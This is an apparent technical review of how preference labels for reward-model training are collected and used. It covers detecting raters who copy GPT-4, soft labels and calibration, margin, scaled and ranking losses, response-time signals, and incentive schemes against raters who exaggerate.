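The new method was far better at catching raters who copied GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds, it scored 0.77, while the older methods scored between 0.40 and 0.45 and so tended to rank cheaters above real raters. With the four weaker models, expectation-maximisation did as well as the new method or better. The GPT-4 result is probably the most relevant today, because models have improved a great deal since then, but it comes from only one model.

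The good result for GPT-4 is consistent with the failed condition, because at most a fifth of the crowd copied the model, so the method mainly compared copiers with raters who hadn't. It can find a minority of copiers, but if most raters copied a model like GPT-4, they could support each other's scores. The cheaters were also simulated and didn't respond to the payment, while real raters could ask several models or change a few answers at random.

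A company doesn't have to run its model on every item. Running it on half was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and a fifth was sometimes enough. If the company doesn't know which model raters use, it can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest. Cheaters who use different models are less of a problem, because they agree less with each other and older methods can detect them.

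A score of 0.85 still means that a cheater outranks a real rater 15% of the time, so a company shouldn't dismiss anyone on this evidence alone, but it could use the scores to decide whose work to check by hand. The scores also can't distinguish copying from sensible help. A rater who asks a model to verify a date and then makes their own judgement may agree with the model for good reasons, and would earn little for it.

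For graded reports, the method inherits the limits of correlated agreement, so it may not elicit preference strength and can't elicit a calibrated probability.

As models improve, the payment could eventually reward mistakes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if models become much more reliable than people, the agreement that remains among people after accounting for the model may reflect shared mistakes. Suppose a model correctly prefers the answer with the right drug dose, but many raters prefer the other because it sounds more confident. Those raters would be paid for their mistake, while a rater who checked the dose and agreed with the model would lose money.

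## Confidence used as a label probability in reward learning

The usual loss for training a reward model treats every choice as certain, with a label of 1 for A and 0 for B. If raters state honest probabilities, a company can replace the 1 or 0 with the rater's stated probability that A is better, which engineers call a soft label.

### From a stated probability to a score gap

Let $p$ be the stated probability that A is better and $d = r_A - r_B$ the gap between the two scores. The loss for one comparison is

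$$L(d) = -p\,\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\ln\left(1-\sigma(d)\right)$$

The slope of the first term is $-p\,(1-\sigma(d))$ and the slope of the second is $(1-p)\,\sigma(d)$, which add up to $\sigma(d) - p$. Training therefore widens the gap while the model's probability for A is below $p$ and narrows it while that probability is above $p$. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

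A 75% label produces a reward gap of 1.10 even if the company has only one judgement of the pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) finds the same stopping point for DPO.

If a hundred raters are each 75% sure of A and all click A, their clicks don't record their doubt, but soft labels do, because each rater gives a probability. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) makes this argument about people who are all 51% sure what a picture shows. Collins, Bhatt and Weller asked 248 people on Prolific for probabilities on 1,000 small, blurry photographs, with about six people per photograph. Image classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on the votes of 51 people per photograph. Each judgement took considerably longer, so the saving in paid time was smaller than the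 saving in people. Participants earned $8 an hour with a possible bonus of up to a dollar more, which suggests that people can give useful probabilities for fairly ordinary pay.

### What a false 95% costs

If a rater is 75% confident that A is better but reports 95%, the target gap rises from 1.10 to 2.94. A model that learns this gap predicts A with 95% confidence on pairs where A is right 75% of the time. Its average loss on these pairs is 0.79, compared with 0.56 for a model that predicts 75%. The exaggerated labels are worse than no labels here, since a model that predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69.

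The gap $d$ also determines how far training moves the language model. In the standard set-up, a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point, and the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the honest label multiplies the odds by 3 and the exaggerated one by 19. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factors are 9 and 361.

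If every rater multiplied their log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by the same factor, a company could undo the damage by raising $\beta$. Such raters might state 95% when they believed 75%, and 75% when they believed 60%. The damage that $\beta$ can't undo comes from raters using different factors, because prompts that happened to go to the raters with the largest factors then count for more. Most pairs have a single rater. Having several reduces the problem, since the fitted gap depends on the average of their labels. If nine raters state 75% and a tenth states 95%, the gap is 1.21, compared with 1.10 if all ten state 75%.

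The Brier rule gives little protection against the errors that move the gap most:

| Rater believes | Rater states | Honest gap | Fitted gap | Average loss from a 50-cent Brier bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.1 cents |
| 75% | 95% | 1.10 | 2.94 | 2.0 cents |
| 75% | 99% | 1.10 | 4.60 | 2.9 cents |
| 95% | 99% | 2.94 | 4.60 | 0.08 cents |

In the last row, the gap grows by more than half and the rater loses less than a tenth of a cent. Under the logarithmic rule, limited and scaled as before, the rater would lose about 0.45 cents, so that rule suits this use better. A company that prefers the Brier rule could cap labels at 95% before training, but this would treat truly certain judgements as slightly doubtful.

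### "Slightly better" as 75%

Raters seldom state a probability, so companies have converted their verbal ratings into probabilities. For its own language models in 2024, Apple assigned 95% to "significantly better", 85% to "better", 75% to "slightly better" and 65% to "negligibly better", which correspond to reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. A rater who clicks "significantly" where an honest rater would click "slightly" makes the same error as in the example above. Apple chose the four probabilities by hand and reports that its method worked better than the margin-based loss Meta had used for Llama 2.

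Later that year, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave the method a theory in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They assume that for any pair, the average label across raters equals the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% of people prefer A and raters can answer only "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0), the assumption holds, for example, when 60% of raters say "better" and 40% say "same". Ordinary clicks satisfy it whenever the company draws raters at random from the population. Liu, Pan and colleagues compare the assumption to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

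Under this condition, finer labels leave the expected loss of every possible reward model unchanged, so with unlimited data they make no difference. With limited data they help because they are less noisy. On the pair that 80% of people prefer, a click has a variance of 0.16. The three-level label above has a variance of 0.06, and a five-level label that is 0.75 for most raters and 1 for the rest has a variance of 0.01. The formal result is that finer labels never increase Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but the theorem doesn't quantify the improvement.

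In the experiments, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the population shares, and the researchers drew labels of different fineness from them. Two small models trained on these labels chose the right answer on a separate benchmark, RewardBench, at these rates:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
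| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On held-out data from the training set, the differences were under one percentage point. The labels were constructed to meet the averaging condition, so the experiments show the value of accurate labels but don't test whether people provide them. If raters habitually overstate their confidence, the labels average to the wrong probability, and collecting more of them only brings the model closer to that wrong value.

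Honest confidence can also violate the condition. Suppose 80% of raters are each 75% sure of A, and the rest are each 75% sure of B. The labels average 65% for A, which gives a reward gap of 0.62, while the 80% share of raters who prefer A would give 1.39. To avoid this, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This asks raters to predict what other people would choose instead of reporting how sure they are. A company that adopts the wording should also pay raters for that prediction.

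### Later changes to the method

Afsharrad and colleagues object that only the engineer's intuition justifies 75% for "slightly better", and their model learns the boundaries between labels instead. It beat soft labels with Apple's percentages in five of six comparisons on RewardBench, by 0.2 to 12 percentage points, and lost the sixth by 4. They don't report error bars, and the results vary so much that the average advantage is uncertain. Their objection is right, but a company could also answer it by collecting several votes on a sample of pairs and checking what share of people choose the answer labeled "slightly better".

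*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* raises the separate problem that a model can match people's choice probabilities and still write worse answers. With plain soft labels, DPO pushes the implicit reward gap between two equally liked answers towards zero, though this helps nobody. The paper's fix multiplies the gap inside the loss by $2p - 1$, so a 50% label has no effect and a 95% label has nearly its full effect. The probability then acts as a weight, and the fitted gap no longer settles at $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Miscalibrated labels would still do harm, but only to a limited extent, since a false 95% has 1.8 times the weight of an honest 75% however long training runs. The experiments used labels from a language model, so they don't test human confidence.

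### One rater's doubt and many raters' disagreement

An average label near 50% can mean that every rater is unsure, for example about which of two drug doses is correct. It can also mean that raters firmly disagree, for example when half want a religious reply to a bereaved user and half want a secular one. The fitted reward gap between the two replies is about zero in both cases, but the company should respond differently. It can settle the dose by asking a pharmacist. Further checking won't settle the disagreement over religion, so the company would do better to find out what this user wants or train a model that can give either reply.

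In practice, annotators' votes split both because they hold different views and because they are unsure, and vote counts mix the two together. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of a sample of preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. The subjective prompts suggest that graders held different views, and the obscure ones suggest that they were unsure.

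Individual probabilities can separate them. If rater $i$ states $p_i$ and the average is $\bar p$, then

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i$$

The first term on the right measures doubt and the second measures disagreement. When everyone says 50%, the total of 0.25 is all doubt. When half say 99% and half say 1%, doubt contributes only 0.01 of the 0.25. Clicks are always 0 or 1, so the whole total looks like disagreement when it is computed from clicks.

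This may be the best reason to want honest confidence from each rater, but it's also where exaggeration does the most damage. Suppose raters are split evenly over the dose, and each is only 55% confident in their preferred answer but reports 95%. Disagreement then appears to account for about four fifths of the total uncertainty, when it really accounts for 1%. The average label is still 50%, so the reward model's loss wouldn't reveal the problem, and the company might build two models to respect a difference in values that doesn't exist.

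A single score per answer can't represent disagreement among raters. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit several reward functions and require that the share of functions preferring A match the share of raters who prefer it. They prove that the number of functions needs to grow only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$. Each function then trains its own language model, and the company can show users several answers or let them choose a model. This suits the bereaved user, but on a factual question where 60% of raters missed a wrong date, the method would assign 60% of the weight to functions that prefer the wrong answer.

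Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer a mean score and a spread. If 75% of people prefer one answer, the difference may be small and judged alike by most people, or large and judged very differently. Comparisons alone can't separate these cases, because multiplying every mean and spread by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per answer, each recording whether it is above a fixed standard, solve this. With standards at 0 and 1, for example, an answer that 84% of people place above the first and 50% above the second has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If the first figure is 69%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Their labels came from other reward models and language-model judges. Human raters could supply them, but paying those raters for agreement could shift the standards,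 as it can shift the boundary of "much better".

### Using estimated disagreement to restrain a reward model

Most existing datasets have one judgement per pair and no stated confidence. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, fill the gap with a language model. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its sampling, and turned the votes into a number $m$ that runs from 0 for a 5–5 split to 1 for a unanimous verdict. An 8–2 split gives 0.6. The loss becomes

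$$-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

so the reward model has to separate the answers further when the verdict is unanimous. This is gentler than a soft label. When the two scores start equal, a 5–5 split still pushes them apart about two thirds as hard as a unanimous vote does, while a soft label of 50% wouldn't push at all.

As a test, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The table shows how closely the reward models' predictions correlated with the average estimate.

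| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | With estimated disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four datasets used in training (100 pairs) | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| Two other datasets (50 pairs) | 0.377 | 0.488 |
| Prompts with several good answers (106 pairs) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Prompts with one right answer (44 pairs) | 0.802 | 0.799 |

Encouragingly, the improvement appears where people would be expected to differ, but most of the gain on new datasets comes from 25 PRISM pairs, where the correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658. The researchers also trained their own model and tuned its learning rate but downloaded the ordinary model from a public source, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with disagreement. Ten samples from one model reflect that model's uncertainty more than the variety of human opinion. Padmakumar and colleagues would prefer several human judgements per pair but consider them too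 expensive.

### Correcting the reports afterwards

The strongest alternative to paying for honest confidence is to accept the confidence raters state and correct it later. If a rater is right 75% of the time when they state 95%, the company can train on 75%. The company doesn't have to explain a scoring rule, so it avoids the confusion that Danz and colleagues found when they showed people the exact incentives.

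One simple correction multiplies a rater's log-odds by a constant. For this rater the constant is 0.37, which also turns a stated 75% into 60%. Estimating one constant per rater should take far fewer items with known answers than the roughly 300 needed to check a single confidence level to within five points, provided the rater overstates log-odds by the same factor at every level.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, tried a correction based on how often each annotator agreed with others. Their annotators classified tweets by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines, classified debunked claims about the pandemic by topic, and reported their confidence. The scores below are macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight.

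| Labels used in training | Vaccine tweets | Pandemic claims |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels without stated confidence | 71.0 | 68.2 |
| Soft labels with stated confidence | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| The same, plus annotators' second choices | 74.5 | – |
| All available information, with the correction | 75.2 | 70.4 |

Stated confidence helped on both datasets, although the paper describes no payment for accuracy. This is evidence for collecting confidence even without a scoring rule. The correction added little on one dataset and made results worse on the other, where annotators overlapped less. Results also varied a lot between test runs, and Wu, Li and colleagues tried several ways of converting ratings to probabilities and kept the best.

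Their formula would also suit preference data poorly. With only two options, it raises the stated confidence of anyone who agrees with peers more often than chance. Suppose a rater chooses A twice as often when a peer chose A as when a peer didn't. The formula turns that rater's stated 75% into 86%, even if the rater was already overconfident. They also acknowledge that poor annotators who agree with each other look reliable. Using questions with known answers is a safer way to correct stated confidence.

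Correction works if a rater's habits are stable, if higher reports always go with higher beliefs, and if the rater makes a real effort. It can undo deliberate exaggeration if the rater exaggerates in the same way every time, but it can't restore a distinction that the rater never reported. If a rater states 95% for both a 75% belief and a 95% belief, correction gives both the same figure, about 85% if the two are equally common. If a rater just leaves the slider at 50%, the report contains no information about their confidence for correction to use.

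Raters can also defeat the method by behaving differently on the pairs the company uses to check them. Suppose a rater recognises these pairs, judges them carefully and gets 75% right, but guesses at random on the rest and states 75% confidence throughout. The company would conclude that the rater was perfectly calibrated and fit a gap of 1.10 to random choices. Raters who learn that the company corrects 95% to 75% could also start saying 99% to make their judgement count, and the company would have to estimate their habits again.

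Repeated pairs are a poor substitute for known answers here. A rater who is 55% sure of a drug dose may choose the same dose every time, because seeing the pair again doesn't give them the knowledge they lack. A company that treated this consistency as accuracy would raise an honest 55% to nearly 100%.

For conscientious raters on flat pay, correction may work as well as a scoring rule, since they have little reason to change their habits. But correction doesn't make a lazy rater read the answers. Correction and scoring-rule payments both require an expensive random sample of ordinary comparisons that specialists have settled. A company can use part of this sample to pay raters for accurate probabilities and the rest to correct any remaining overconfidence.

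## Strength used as a reward gap, a weight or a ranking

A company can use a label such as "much better" to decide how far apart two scores should be, how much a comparison should count in training, or which comparisons should have wider gaps than others. None of these uses requires converting the label into a probability. Each assumes something different about what raters mean by strength, so the same false report harms training differently in each.

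### The formulas

Let $d$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Let $m$ be the reported strength, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The plain loss is $-\ln\sigma(d)$. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap, so that the reward model had to separate the answers further when the preference was stronger:

$$-\ln\sigma(d-m)$$

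Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the plain loss by the strength instead, which they call a scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-m\,\ln\sigma(d)$$

If the current gap is 1.1, the plain loss is 0.29. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.64, and a weight of 3 raises it to 0.86. A margin of 3 raises it to 2.04, even though the model already scores the right answer higher.

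Margins and weights also lead to different reward gaps at the end of training. Suppose 75% of raters choose A, which gives a gap of 1.10 under the plain loss. With margins, the gap settles at 1.78 if every rater says "slightly better" and at 3.70 if every rater says "much better". With weights, it stays at 1.10 in both cases, because the weight multiplies the votes for A and B equally. The weighted gap changes only if raters who choose A report different strengths from those who choose B. If everyone who chooses A says "much better" and everyone who chooses B says "slightly better", A's votes have nine times the total weight of B's and the gap is 2.20.

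Using strength as a margin therefore makes it a distance in the reward model's units, while using it as a weight makes it count as extra votes. The weight is easier to defend because raters don't know the reward model's units. A gap of 3 in those units means that 95% of people would choose the better answer, and the words "much better" don't imply that.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid the question of units by using only the order of strengths. They sort comparisons within a group, such as one rater's work, from strongest to weakest. They then train the reward model to put the gaps in that order. For a stronger preference with gap $d_1$ and a weaker one with gap $d_2$, the model maximises

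$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison is always ranked last, so the model also learns to give each chosen answer the higher score. If the stronger preference has a gap of 2.1 and the weaker one a gap of 1.1, the loss is 0.69. If the gaps are swapped, it is 1.51. The loss uses only the order of the rater's preferences, so it is the same whether one is twice or ten times as strong as the other. A comparison with no others to rank against gets the plain loss.

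### The HelpSteer2-Preference results

Wang and colleagues collected their data through Scale AI, a data vendor, with three to five raters for most pairs of answers. Each rater first scored both answers separately on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both answers as invalid. The scale had no option for a tie because the researchers wanted raters to look closely for small differences.

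The guidelines defined each level of strength by the kind of fault. Raters were to use "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity, formatting or taste, and "much better" when one answer was correct and the other wasn't. A wrong drug dose should therefore count for more than a spelling mistake, even if both are easy to spot. Specialists could check labels defined this way, so a company could pay for accurate ones as it would on any question with a known answer. The published account of raters' pay mentions the project, their skills and the local cost of living, but no reward for accuracy.

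Raters often disagreed, and their original reports had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where the weighting penalises large disagreements most. The researchers kept the three most similar reports for each pair and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining reports were still more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs with a kappa of 0.878. Much of that improvement is automatic, because keeping the most similar reports would raise agreement even among raters who guessed. The filter can also discard a better-informed report, such as one from the only rater who checked a date.

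The reported strengths correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness scores. But the raters gave the strengths and the scores in the same sitting, so the correlation is better evidence that the raters were consistent than that they were accurate.

The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with each loss. Half started from an ordinary Llama model, and half from one that had already learned to predict the helpfulness scores. Their scores on RewardBench were:

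| Loss | Started from Llama | Started from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored higher both times, but only by about a point, and Wang and colleagues give no error bars. For each loss, they tried three learning rates and several saved versions of the model and reported the best benchmark score, which makes small differences less certain. Filtering mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Restoring the pairs whose reports varied widely lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the reports instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3.

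The advantage mostly disappeared when language models were trained directly with DPO versions of the same losses. On Arena-Hard, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about three points. All were below the original model's 55.7.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss did better because a large margin can push the model away from predictions that are already correct. They also expect the scaled loss to handle mistakes better, since raters more often choose the wrong answer when the difference is slight, and those labels get the least weight. This is a good argument about honest mistakes, but it doesn't apply to a careless rater who always says "much better", because each of that rater's wrong choices would count three times.

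### Response time and agreement as substitutes

Asking raters how strong their preferences are takes time, and they may not answer honestly. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore look for signs of strength that a company could record anyway. One is response time, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Some people are faster at everything, but ranking each rater's choices separately should remove much of that difference.

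It did so in simulations, each with 50 training comparisons from groups that worked at different speeds. When both choices and response times were noisy, ranking within groups raised accuracy to 80.8%, from 76.9% with the plain loss. Ranking everyone together lowered it to 71.0%, and shuffling the times lowered it to 67.3%. The gain was smaller, from 76.3% to 77.7%, in a simulation based on a standard psychological model of decisions, where times were a less reliable guide to strength. Both simulations were designed so that stronger preferences produced faster answers.

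The researchers then used MultiPref, the same chatbot comparisons to which Zhang, Pang and colleagues had added simulated cheaters. Four people had judged each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one randomly chosen judgement per pair, and compared several sources of strength over 30 runs:

| Source of strength | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
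| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Rater's stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four people | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Ranking by response time worked no better than ranking at random. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded time was misleading because it included time spent on other ratings and written explanations. Ranking by stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, partly because a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different strength to rank against. The experiment didn't vary how raters were paid, so it can't show whether more honest reports would have helped more.

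Agreement was clearly useful, matching the plain loss's final score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. But it needs four judgements per pair, so the company would still have to buy about 2.8 times as many judgements. The agreement score also counts a "clear" preference twice as much as a "slight" one, so it relies partly on stated strength. A fairer comparison would have given the plain loss all four judgements too.

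Even with perfect records, these substitutes would measure how easily people see a difference more than how much it matters. Both would rank an obvious typo above a wrong drug dose that takes several minutes to check. The rater who looked up a date would appear to have almost no preference, because they took a long time to answer and few others agreed.

Response time is also easy to distort. A careless rater paid per item might answer fastest on the pairs they didn't read, which would then look like their strongest preferences. Raters who learned that fast answers count for more could click faster. Agreement between raters is harder for one person to fake, but it is only as reliable as the raters, who would also agree closely if they copied the same language model.

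A company that only wants a more accurate reward model could reasonably pay for several judgements per pair before trying a complicated payment rule. It would still need honest reports from individual annotators to identify one who noticed something the others missed, or to learn how much an error matters.

### Why raters might exaggerate

Raters may be tempted to misreport preference strength to save effort or earn a bonus. They may also care about how the model behaves, and strength labels give them a way to influence it.

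Suppose ten raters compare two replies to the bereaved user. Six prefer the secular reply and four prefer the religious one, all only slightly. Under the scaled loss, honest ratings give a gap of 0.41 in favour of the secular reply. If the four claim that the religious reply is "much better", their votes count as twelve against six, and the gap becomes 0.69 in favour of the religious reply. If the six then exaggerate too, the gap returns to 0.41 in favour of the secular reply, but the labels no longer show how strong the raters' preferences are.

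A margin gives the four less influence in this example. Their exaggeration reduces the gap from 0.73 to 0.40 but doesn't reverse it. One label can push on the gap with a force of at most 1, however large its margin, while a weight of 3 allows up to 3.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that people can gain by exaggerating their preferences even without strength labels. In its model, people choose with some randomness, and the company pools everyone's choices. A person always gains by acting as if their preferences were stronger, so there is no best report. Someone who would honestly choose A 75% of the time could double the apparent strength of their preference by choosing it 90% of the time. If people can only click on a choice, they can't exaggerate any further once they always choose A, but a strength scale lets them.

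A rater can also gain by misreporting which answer they prefer when there are several to compare. Ordinary RLHF in effect favours answers that beat many others, so a rater can help a favourite by voting against its closest rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learned voting rules, concludes that annotators become strategic once they understand how a company combines their reports.

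That conclusion seems too strong for most paid work, because one rater among thousands has little influence and few people care how a chatbot answers a stranger's tax question. The risk is greater on politics or religion, or when an organised group does much of the rating. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters made it racist within a day, partly by sending it extremely racist messages. The messages weren't paid ratings, but they show what can happen when people care more about the result than about giving representative examples.

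Small accuracy bonuses won't stop annotators who care about the outcome from overstating their confidence. Under a 50-cent Brier bonus, stating 95% instead of an honest 75% costs an annotator only about 2 cents, so anyone who values the extra influence more than that will exaggerate.

### Charging for influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when several groups share one language model, each should pay for the harm its influence does to the others. Each group submits a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider then trains the language model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model.

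For example, suppose two hospitals must share either Model X or Model Y. The first hospital values X at $5,000 and Y at $3,000, while the second values them at $2,000 and $6,000. Y has the higher total value, $9,000 against $7,000. If the first hospital claims that X is worth $10,000 to it, the provider chooses X and the first hospital gains $2,000. But under the payment rule it must pay the $4,000 that the second hospital loses by getting X instead of Y, so lying leaves it $2,000 worse off than honesty.

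This payment adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment from auction theory to include the training penalty. Sun and colleagues prove that it makes honesty a group's best strategy whatever other groups report. Under common training rules, any other payment that does this differs only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect. If errors in the process change each reported reward by at most $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by lying.

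In experiments with Llama 2 7B, one group wanted harmless answers and another wanted funny ones. A group that exaggerated its size or its disagreement with the other group got a model it liked better, but the payment cancelled the gain. The researchers generated the exaggerations with formulas they chose, so the experiments don't test whether people would understand the payment.

Calculating the payment also takes a lot of computation. The provider has to know which model it would have trained without each group, so $n$ groups require $n$ extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using saved versions of the model from the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can make some payments negative.

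The scheme suits a few customers who use the model and can put a monetary value on it. It is impractical for a workforce of a thousand raters because it would require a thousand extra runs. It also gives raters who don't care about the model no reason to work carefully, because they have nothing to gain from influencing it.

A company could use influence as the reward, though this would motivate only people who want it. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), workers report preference probabilities over many rounds, and the platform adjusts how much each worker's reports count. This is meant to give honest workers more influence or pay over the whole period than they could get by lying.

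Fickinger and colleagues instead learn from choices that have consequences for the person making them. In their analysis of a vote among three people with three options, a voter can gain by lying for a third of possible preferences when only the result matters to them. This falls to a ninth when their own choice matters to them as much as the result. A subscriber choosing a draft of their own cover letter is in a similar position, since exaggerating could leave them with a worse letter.

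### Medians, caps and separate scales

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to limit exaggeration without payments. In their example, one person values only one feature of an answer, say brevity, and another values only a second feature, say warmth. The first reply scores 0.5 on both features, and the second scores 0.75 on brevity and zero on warmth. If both people are honest, the first reply wins 1 to 0.75. If the person who values brevity pretends to dislike warmth as much as the other person likes it, warmth cancels out and the second reply wins 0.75 to 0.5.

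They prove that one such person can make an existing training method almost worthless in the worst case. They also prove that, with $k$ people, any method that never rewards lying can achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit in the worst case. The proof adapts a famous result about voting, which says that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

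Their compromise is to estimate how much each person values each feature and take the median. If five people value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and median are both 3. If the last person claims 500, the mean rises to 102 but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for uncertainty in each estimate by choosing the model that does best in the worst plausible case. The possible gain from lying then falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of judgements per person.

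The guarantee requires that each score be a weighted sum of known features and that the language model be able to change each feature's average level independently. Neither condition obviously holds when the reward model is large. Taking the median also discards honest extremes. If the fifth person really values warmth at 500, perhaps because cold replies cause them serious distress, the model won't reflect that value.

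Capping the scale has a similar drawback. A top label of 3 limits each rater to three votes per pair, but a wrong drug dose can then count only three times as much as a misplaced comma.

A company could instead adjust each rater's scale separately, so that someone who always reports high strengths gains nothing. But this discards real differences between the pairs that raters saw. Suppose two raters have identical values, but one sees pairs whose options differ by 1 and 2, and the other sees pairs whose options differ by 2 and 10. If the company stretches each rater's reports to run from 0 to 1, a difference of 2 becomes 1 for the first rater and 0 for the second. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves more generally that adjusting each person's scores in isolation and then combining them item by item can't always recover preferences that everyone shares when each person has scored only some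 of the items. The company has to set the scales by comparing raters with each other, which requires them to judge some of the same pairs.

A common scale doesn't remove the incentive to lie either. Sun and colleagues assume that every group's reward model uses one, and still find that groups gain by claiming to value their least favourite answer even less than they do.

### Which loss tolerates which error

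| Error in the strength reports | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Ranking within each rater's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater uses stronger labels than the guidelines intend | Gaps are too wide on that rater's pairs | That rater's choices count too much | No effect if the order stays the same |
| A rater always says "much better" | All of that rater's pairs get the largest margin | Each choice counts three times | Same as the plain loss |
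| A rater exaggerates only on favourite topics | Gaps are too wide on those topics | Those choices count up to three times | Those topics move up the order |
| Strength is random | Gaps are too wide by random amounts | Training is noisier but not biased | Gaps become too similar |

Ranking is the best protection against raters who use the scale differently. It also suits a company that suspects its labels are drifting, because the company can rank labels separately within each batch. But ranking can't detect a rater who exaggerates selectively, as someone with strong views about one topic would.

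The scaled loss should be the safest when strength ratings are random. If a rater picks 1, 2 or 3 at random, the scaled loss still pushes each reward gap in the same direction, on average, as the plain loss does, and the extra noise is roughly equivalent to losing a seventh of the data. A random ranking does more harm because it trains the reward model to give similar gaps to a typing error and a wrong drug dose, which may be why it scored 4.9 points below the plain loss on RewardBench 2. But real inconsistency is rarely this random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it skews ratings in a particular direction, so the errors would not average out.

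The margin loss is the hardest to recommend for unverified reports, since it needs strengths on the same scale as the rewards. Before choosing any of these losses, a company could train one reward model with the original strength labels and another with those labels shuffled within each rater's work. If the second model predicts specialists' judgements just as well, the original strength labels add nothing, and the company should pay for better ones or stop collecting them.
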